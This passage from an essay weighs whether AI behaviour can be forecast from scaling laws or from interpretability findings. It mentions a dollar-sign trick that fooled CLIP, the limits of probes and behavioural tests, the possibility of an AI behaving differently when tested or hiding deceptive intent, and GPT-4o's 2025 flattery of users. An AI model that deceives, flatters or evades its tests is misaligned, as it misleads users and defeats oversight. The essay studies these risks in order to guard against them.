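where C is the amount of computation, c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to small models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the removable part by about 11%, and 10,000 times as much reduces it by about 37%.

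OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecast did not require predicting any of GPT-4's individual weights, and the experiments on training runs suggest that no one could have predicted them.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on a task about judging whether a bet had been wise, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. They found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

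One reason is that many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A small, steady improvement in the average step can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

The loss is also averaged over so many tokens that a large change in rare behavior may barely affect it. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model reveals a password. If the loss on that token changed by 10, making that token about 22,000 times more or less likely, the average would change by only 0.00001.

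In the comments on Park's essay, Esben Kran pointed to a more flexible kind of scaling law that allows for bends in the curve. Park replied that such a law is guaranteed to extrapolate only until the next bend. Park is right, and this also limits coarse-grained forecasts, because a curve fitted to past models doesn't show where the next bend will be.

### Forecasts from internal findings

The most direct test of Park's conclusion is whether people who found something inside a network could then predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sometimes they could. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and found a unit that responded both to piggy banks and to the written characters "$$$". This suggested that dollar signs could make CLIP mistake other things for piggy banks. When the researchers put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP did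 label it a piggy bank. Ordinary tests with unaltered photographs would probably not have revealed this. In a similar test of circuit tracing, swapping Texas features for California ones changed the model's answer as expected.

Other findings didn't hold up. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most strongly activated one unit seemed to have something in common. With a different collection of sentences, the same unit responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying a group of units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they slightly changed the task's format, those units accounted for less of the model's performance.

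Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal state using a small number of active units at a time. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probe, a simple baseline, also uses the network's internal state. It computes a weighted sum of internal values, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and in DeepMind's tests it worked almost perfectly even on kinds of request it hadn't been fitted to. The result counts against one way of explaining networks, but it supports forecasting from their internals.

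A probe can flag a harmful request without showing how the network uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations rather than causes. For example, a probe might respond to rude wording that happens to accompany harmful requests, and so miss a harmful request that is worded politely. Explaining the mechanism could reveal this weakness before anyone exploited it.

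These cases contradict the claim that internal findings can't predict behaviour in new situations, but they don't show that the predictions are dependable. None of them involved an AI acting for weeks in a changing environment, which is the case Park had in mind.

### Averages and exceptions

The dispute is over whether the aggregate quantities that people can predict are the ones they need to know. Erik and Beren hoped that questions such as "is this model deceptive?" would have coarse-grained answers that researchers could read from the network. Park thought that deceptive intent was probably spread across fine details of the network, as a behavioural trait is spread across many genes. Irreducibility doesn't settle this, because an irreducible process can have easily predicted features, such as the first four digits of Rule 30's rows, and nobody has proved whether deception is such a feature.

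A good average forecast can also be useless for safety. Suppose an AI does something harmful in 1% of its tasks. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of harm every time gets an almost perfect Brier score of about 0.02, but never singles out a dangerous task. That forecast might be all an insurer needs, but someone deciding whether to stop the AI mid-task needs to know about that particular task.

Behavioural tests have a related limit. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI doesn't behave differently when tested.

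So far, however, behaviour has often been the better source of warnings. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed it in the answers, and engineers fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts, who defends interpretability, concedes that as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or helped with the repair. To judge a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests no longer suffice. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues against expecting interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards, an expectation its author once held. But a method that is too unreliable to certify that an AI is safe can still catch a danger that every other test has missed.
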